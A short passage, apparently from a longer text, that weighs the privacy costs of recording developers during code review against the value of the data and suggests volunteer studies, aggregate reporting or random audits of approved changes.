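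Collecting such detailed evidence can invade people's privacy. Screen recordings can capture private messages and customers' data, and a manager could use reading times to rank staff. Developers who know this may leave diffs open without reading them, which would make the measurements unreliable. A company can limit the harm by recording volunteers for a week, keeping the raw data away from managers and publishing only totals, though totals can still identify people in a team of three. Most companies would probably learn more from rereading a few hundred randomly chosen changes a year and questioning the people who approved them than from recording everyone all the time.
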